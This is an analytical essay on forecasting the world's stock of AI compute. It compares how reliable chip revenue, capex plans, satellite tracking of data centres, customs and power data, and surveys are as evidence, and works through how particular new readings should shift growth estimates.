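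Other forecasters would model the limits in advance. Someone who counts wafers can see a limit before it shows in sales data. New factories take so long to build that most of the leading-edge capacity for 2028 is already under construction or in operation. Carey's early warning about OpenAI's tenfold trend also supports this approach.

However, modellers can be badly wrong about when a slowdown will start. A forecaster who concluded at the end of 2023 that growth in additions would immediately slow to 1.55x a year would have predicted about 3 million H100e for 2025. The actual figure was about 14 million. Forecasters who predict a slowdown too early have to explain the same error every year, and may be tempted to drop the argument shortly before the slowdown happens.

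The choice also affects forecasts of AI progress. When the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027, it estimated when AI might go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the group expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, and accounting for that changed the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This judgement about future growth pushed the estimate back by six months to a year.

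Another complaint is that some of the trends rest on too little data. AI 2027 has the leading company's revenue roughly tripling each year, which critics said was based on just two figures for OpenAI, about $1 billion in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. The defence was that the industry had only about two years of relevant revenue, though with more than one data point a year, and that companies' own projections showed similar growth. The forecast was close at first. AI 2027 predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion in 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

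The objection still holds after one good result, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. With no scatter around the line, a forecaster can't estimate the error in the growth rate from the data and has to set the whole standard deviation by judgement. The same applies to Dean's increase for packaging and memory, which depends on the change between 2023 and 2024. The 2.5x trend for additions is based on about ten quarters, enough to estimate the scatter, but they all come from a single investment boom, so they can't show how often such booms end.

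## Which evidence should carry most weight?

Evidence about AI compute deserves more weight if it measures computing power directly, covers the date in question, comes from someone with little to gain from the result, doesn't share inputs with the other evidence, and has been accurate before. No kind of evidence does well on all five.

| Evidence | What it measures | How far ahead it reaches | Who gains if people believe it | Record |
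|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip revenue and supplier guidance | Money paid for chips | Guidance adds a quarter to a few years | Suppliers, though auditors check the accounts | Close on totals; guidance often too low |
| Capex plans | Money for chips, buildings and power | About a year | Buyers courting investors and suppliers | Poor guide to opening dates |
| Satellite images and permits | Cooling and power equipment | 2–3 years | Firms that sell the data | Good on size, worse on dates |
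| Customs records | Goods crossing borders | Not at all | Hardly anyone | Miss many chips |
| Power contracts and disclosures | Electricity a site can use | Several years | Developers courting investors | Good on size once sites are open |
| Announced projects | Intentions | Several years | Developers | Often late |
| Surveys | Beliefs | Any date | Hardly anyone | Too low on spending and revenue |

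### Revenue and guidance

Audited revenue is the best evidence of how many chips companies have bought, since executives who misstate it risk prosecution. But it measures money, and Nvidia doesn't publish a full breakdown by chip. Huang said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, excluding China, for $100 billion. You et al. estimate about $126 billion for the same chips, based on Nvidia's quarterly accounts and its comments on its product mix.

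Rounding could explain much of that gap. If it doesn't, some of the money may be attributable to Blackwell, which provides more computing power per dollar. Attributing all $26 billion to Blackwell would raise the world total by about 0.8 million H100e, or 4% of the computing power designers had sold by the end of 2025. That is a small error compared with those in most other evidence.

Suppliers' guidance extends the same evidence a little further into the future. Suppliers have a reason to guide low, because investors punish companies that miss their own targets. S&P Global found that suppliers had repeatedly beaten their guidance. Orders can also depend on very few buyers. Nvidia's annual filing mentions one "AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies this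 company as almost certainly OpenAI.

### From spending to working chips

Capex plans look further ahead than sales data, but how much capacity they will buy is easy to misread. Patel's interviewer noted in March 2026 that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend $600 billion that year. That would rent close to 50 GW for a year, yet Patel expected only about 20 GW of new capacity in the United States. He attributed the gap to timing. Companies had paid for part of the 2026 capacity in 2025, and part of their 2026 spending was for turbines, power agreements and buildings they would need later.

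Much of the gap arises because a year's rent covers only part of the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. At that price, $600 billion buys about 16 GW, even if every dollar goes to sites that open the same year.

The timing of payments reduces this further. Suppose companies pay for servers in the year a site opens and for everything else a year earlier, and the total cost of the capacity they open grows 1.7x a year. This year's capex then includes part of the cost of next year's larger openings, which makes it 1.22 times the cost of the capacity opened this year. At that ratio, $600 billion of capex corresponds to about 13 GW opened this year.

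If the same companies decided to grow only 1.3x next year, their capex this year would fall by about a tenth, even though they would receive just as many chips this year. A drop in capex can therefore signal a slowdown a year ahead, but the drop is small enough that higher memory prices could easily hide it.

Epoch AI assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after the designer books the sale. The faster the stock grows, the larger the share of chips sold but not yet running. With a delay of one quarter, 78% of all chips ever sold are running if the stock grows 2.7x a year, and 90% if it grows 1.5x a year. Because of this delay, the running stock keeps growing quickly for a while after sales slow, so someone who only watched data centres would notice the slowdown late.

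Installed chips aren't always in use. Because of idle time and maintenance, a data centre's average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI. A developer's share also depends partly on which chips are counted as its own. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, and counting the chips it uses for this could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total.

### Data centres seen from above

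Researchers can estimate a data centre's size without the owner's help because its cooling equipment has to remove the heat its chips produce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database built this way. Epoch AI's researchers find a site through news or permits, buy satellite images, and count the cooling units and their fans. They use these counts to estimate the cooling capacity and then the IT power. They then estimate the computing power from the IT power and what they know about the owner's recent chip purchases.

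The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

The researchers think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, though they tuned their cooling model on some of the data they used to test it. They have also made larger errors, such as when they first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

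Errors at single sites matter less for the total. If the errors at 96 equally large sites were independent, the error in their combined power would be only about 3%. A wrong assumption that affects every site, such as how much power the non-chip parts of servers use, would not average out.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it had found held 44% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That interval implies that the world's total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what Epoch AI has found.

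Opening dates are harder to estimate than size. The next table compares the dates that Epoch AI expected in June 2026 with its later records.

| Site | Stage (H100e) | Date expected in June 2026 | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million | 1 July | Reached on 15 June |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 820,000 | 21 June | In September, due on 19 October; listed by late November |
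| Abilene, Texas | 1.0 million | 1 November | Listed by late November |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 1.0 million | 1 October | 637,000 or less in late November |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 990,000 | 15 November | 637,000 or less in late November |

New Carlisle ran about four months behind the June forecast, which looked only ten days ahead. In June, Epoch AI also recorded 760,000 H100e as already operating at Prometheus, but its late-November list of the five largest sites left Prometheus out, even though the smallest site listed had 637,000. Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate or changed what it counts as one site, so even observations of finished buildings can be revised.

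Tracking can also miss growth. The June data showed 310,000 H100e at Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, with no planned expansion, but the site had 637,000 by late November. Epoch AI notes that high-resolution images are sporadic, so a site may have already reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time Epoch's records show it passing 1 GW.

### Customs records

Governments collect customs records for their own purposes, so the records depend little on anyone's view of AI. They are most useful for tracking where chips go. Epoch AI combines them with estimates of domestic production and finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

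Trade statistics are a poor guide to the total stock of AI chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, finds that the United States reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023. Reported imports and domestic production together account for just half of the chips the country consumes. The rest presumably arrive inside finished products. AI chips often cross borders inside servers, so counting only chips misses them, and counting all servers includes many that have nothing to do with AI.

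The monthly figures are also noisy. Worldwide AI-related imports fell 17% between January and February 2022 in a Federal Reserve (2026) series. Smuggling is another gap, and Epoch AI has to estimate it largely from indictments and journalism.

### Power contracts and disclosures

A power contract or a turbine order can reveal plans two or three years before the chips arrive. The power secured limits what a site can run, but a company can sell the capacity or leave it unused, and a turbine deposit is small compared with the cost of the chips.

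Power figures are more reliable once a site is running. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100e. A separate method, using press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending and the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Methods that nearly agree on the level in one year can therefore disagree widely about growth. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in 2025 by the power method and 3.2x by the spending method.

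The conversion also assumes that OpenAI meant IT power. If it meant the power of whole facilities, it had just over 1 million H100e.

The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a rival. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests that the memo may have overstated it. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could also explain why Anthropic's spending was low relative to its reported capacity. A source's motive is a reason to widen the interval around its figure, but it is hard to guess whether the figure is too high or too low.

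### Announced projects and opinion

Reports in 2026 disagreed about whether data centre construction was running late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported that projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their dates by more than three months, which the companies denied. The Oxford Smith School found that up to 50% of planned AI data centres were behind schedule. SemiAnalysis called such claims amusing. Over six months, its own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies in North America build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation sites, where they rent space.

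Both sides could be right. Suppose additions grow 2.5x a year and 40% of new capacity opens a quarter late. Then 40% of the last quarter's new capacity slips into the next year, but the first quarter gains some from the year before. The year's additions fall by only 8%, or by 15% if the delay is two quarters. If the same share was late the year before, the growth rate doesn't change. SemiAnalysis may also have expected delays from the start.

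SynMax, the satellite data company behind the 40% figure, has tested its forecasts on 168 projects that were due to open by June 2026. Among projects whose reported dates were earlier than the earliest date SynMax thought possible, 99% of the capacity did not come online. In another post, SynMax raised the concern that companies announce 2027 opening dates as placeholders they don't realistically expect to meet. SynMax sells its forecasts and SemiAnalysis sells a competing model, so neither is a neutral judge.

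Counts of cancelled projects are even harder to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Data Center Watch found that at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion were delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 3.4 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt, but the count mixes projects that will open a few months late with ones that will never open. Announced projects are best treated as candidates that need a permit, a power supply and visible construction before they carry much weight.

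Opinion surveys should carry the least weight in estimating the size of the stock. The AI Digest respondents' median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, although most people who answer such surveys have read the same published figures as everyone else. Surveys are more useful for events that can't be predicted from sales records, such as a war over Taiwan or new limits on chip exports.

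### Sources that share inputs

Many estimates of AI compute agree because they use the same numbers. The table shows the main inputs to Epoch AI's estimates, and what would happen to each if Nvidia's average price were lower than Epoch assumes.

| Estimate | Main inputs | Effect of a lower Nvidia price |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Company accounts, analysts' prices and volumes, Amazon's sites | Rises |
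| Chips owned by each company | Chips sold, company disclosures, analysts | Rises |
| AI's use of wafers, packaging and memory | Chips sold, parts needed for each chip | Rises |
| Compute at tracked sites | Cooling equipment, likely mix of chips | Hardly changes |
| Share of world compute at tracked sites | Compute at tracked sites, chips sold | Falls |
| OpenAI's compute | Disclosed power, Nvidia's mix of chips | Hardly changes |

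If the true price were 10% lower, Nvidia would have sold 11% more chips and the world's total would be about 7% larger. The first three estimates would all be wrong in the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Epoch AI calculates how much packaging and memory AI chips use from its own chip sales data, so a plausible result for either doesn't confirm the sales figure.

Amazon's Trainium2 shows how an error can spread. The original estimate by You and colleagues was 2.5 million chips. It was based on a count of about 1.3 million at two Amazon campuses, which they judged to be half of the total. Morgan Stanley had estimated from packaging orders that TSMC would make 1.1 to 1.4 million in 2025, which You and colleagues thought was too low. Amazon's own figure turned out to be 1.4 million.

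Later estimates from Epoch AI imply about 1 million chips at the two campuses, or 70% of Amazon's total. The original count at the sites was therefore too high by a factor of about 1.3, and the assumption about their share of the total added another factor of nearly 1.4 to the overestimate. Checking the sales estimate against Epoch AI's site data would have shown perfect agreement, because one was derived from the other. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of its ownership data when it estimates compute at a site.

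Different organisations often rely on the same sources. The Federal Reserve's staff used Epoch AI's data for their chart of AI clusters. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* and the Tom's Hardware article both repeat one Financial Times report, which took its data from SynMax. SemiAnalysis supplied chip prices and most of the Huawei count for Epoch AI's sales data, and SemiAnalysis's founder supplied the lithography estimate for Europe 2031.

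If *n* estimates have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. When ρ is 0.7, averaging five estimates is only as accurate as averaging about 1.3 independent ones. A forecaster would learn more from one new disclosure of units sold, like Amazon's, than from several more estimates based on Nvidia's accounts.

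### An ordering by horizon

Sales and orders should carry most weight in forecasts for the next year. They cover more than 90% of the market, while site tracking covers less than half, and many of the chips that will be running in a year are already on order.

For forecasts one to three years ahead, component manufacturing capacity and data centre construction are better evidence. Companies can now build a large data centre on empty land and start running it in under two years, so satellite images can show much of what will open in 2027 and 2028. The estimate of running chips should be the smaller of two numbers, the chips available and the chips that powered buildings can hold. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started, which limits most of its coverage to the next two or three years.

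Beyond that, a forecaster has to rely on EUV output, finance and AI revenue. Patel calculated that for Anthropic, $60 billion of extra annual revenue would require about $40 billion of compute, which is 4 GW at $10 billion a year per gigawatt. At growth of 2.5x a year, the chips sold in 2027 would need 50 to 58 GW. At Patel's ratios, that would add $500 billion to $580 billion to the world's annual compute bill, and AI revenue would have to rise by $750 billion to $870 billion to cover it. Some of those chips will be used for research or to choose advertisements, and investors can cover a shortfall for a year or two, though they are unlikely to do so for five years.

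This ordering has a weakness, which is that financing can change much faster than chip-making capacity. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast in November 2026 partly because lenders had become warier. In June, Epoch AI had projected that capital spending by five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would mean they need outside money to keep growing. But its August case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

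Most financing problems should show up in orders, since a company that can't borrow stops buying chips. But they may show up only after lenders have become less willing to lend. It therefore makes sense to keep giving sales and orders the most weight for the next year, and to extend the forecast range downward when borrowing costs jump.

For long-range forecasts, EUV capacity and finance rank first only because the other evidence is worse. Estimates based on either are uncertain. Raising AI's assumed share of EUV capacity from 50% to 70% raises the ceiling by 40%, and SemiAnalysis changed its 2030 spending forecast by as much in 11 days. But announced projects for 2030 depend on the same financing and EUV machines, and a trend fitted to one boom can't show when the boom will end.

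The fitted trend is still a useful check at every horizon. A forecaster who expects additions to grow 1.5x a year, when they have grown 2.5x since 2024, should be able to say which component, building or buyer will fall short, and when. For forecasts of the next year, though, the trend adds little to the sales data because Epoch AI fitted it to those data.

### Readings that should change a forecast

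Epoch AI last updated its chip sales data on 24 November 2026. Sales for the final quarter of 2026 will be the most informative number in the coming releases. How far that number should move a forecast depends on how much quarterly growth usually varies. The six quarterly rises from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025 have a standard deviation of about 0.09 in logs.

The next table starts from the combined estimate that additions grow 2.28x a year, with a standard deviation of 0.13. At that pace, they would rise 23% in a typical quarter.

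| Rise in additions in the last quarter of 2026 | New estimate of annual growth | Change in forecast additions for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.09x | −23% |
| 10% | 2.17x | −13% |
| 23% | 2.28x | None |
| 40% | 2.41x | +18% |

Most of the change in the last column comes from the new starting level. After a 10% rise, for example, 2027 starts 10% lower than expected, and slower growth removes only another 3%. The calculation assumes that sales lost in a weak quarter are lost for good. If they are only delayed until a new chip arrives, as happened with Google's TPUs in 2026, the cut should be perhaps half as large.

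Nvidia will report its results before Epoch AI publishes its estimate. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, Nvidia's computing revenue has to rise about 11% a quarter for the computing power it adds to grow 2.28x a year, and about 14% a quarter for 2.5x. Slower revenue growth could be enough in the first quarters of Rubin sales, because each dollar should buy more computing power.

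The large cloud companies' plans for 2027 should get about half weight. If these companies raised capex by 30% instead of the recent 70%, the money would support growth in additions of about 1.9x. Moving the estimate halfway from 2.28x to 1.9x gives 2.1x. The half weight is a judgement, made because companies revise these plans during the year and other buyers can take the chips they leave.

A delay at a single site should barely change a global forecast. For example, Colossus 2 is due to grow from 946 to 1,531 MW by 25 February 2027, according to Epoch AI. At the site's present ratio of computing power to electricity, the extra 585 MW would provide about 0.7 million H100e, or 1% of what the world might add that year.

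A delay across many sites matters more than a delay at one. If 40% of the capacity due in 2027 slips by a quarter, and projects in 2026 had not slipped, the forecast of newly running chips should fall by 8%. The forecast of chips sold should stay the same unless inventories also rise. This comparison requires a fixed list of sites, because Epoch AI's list grew from 86 sites to 96 in about two months and each addition raises its total.

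For 2028, TSMC's guidance on packaging growth is the most important number to watch. The current guidance of 1.8x a year allows additions of computing power to grow about 2.4x. If TSMC lowered its guidance to 1.5x, that would fall to 2.0x. A forecaster who thinks packaging is the tightest limit should then lower their growth forecast by the full amount, while one who thinks wafers or memory are tighter should lower it by less.
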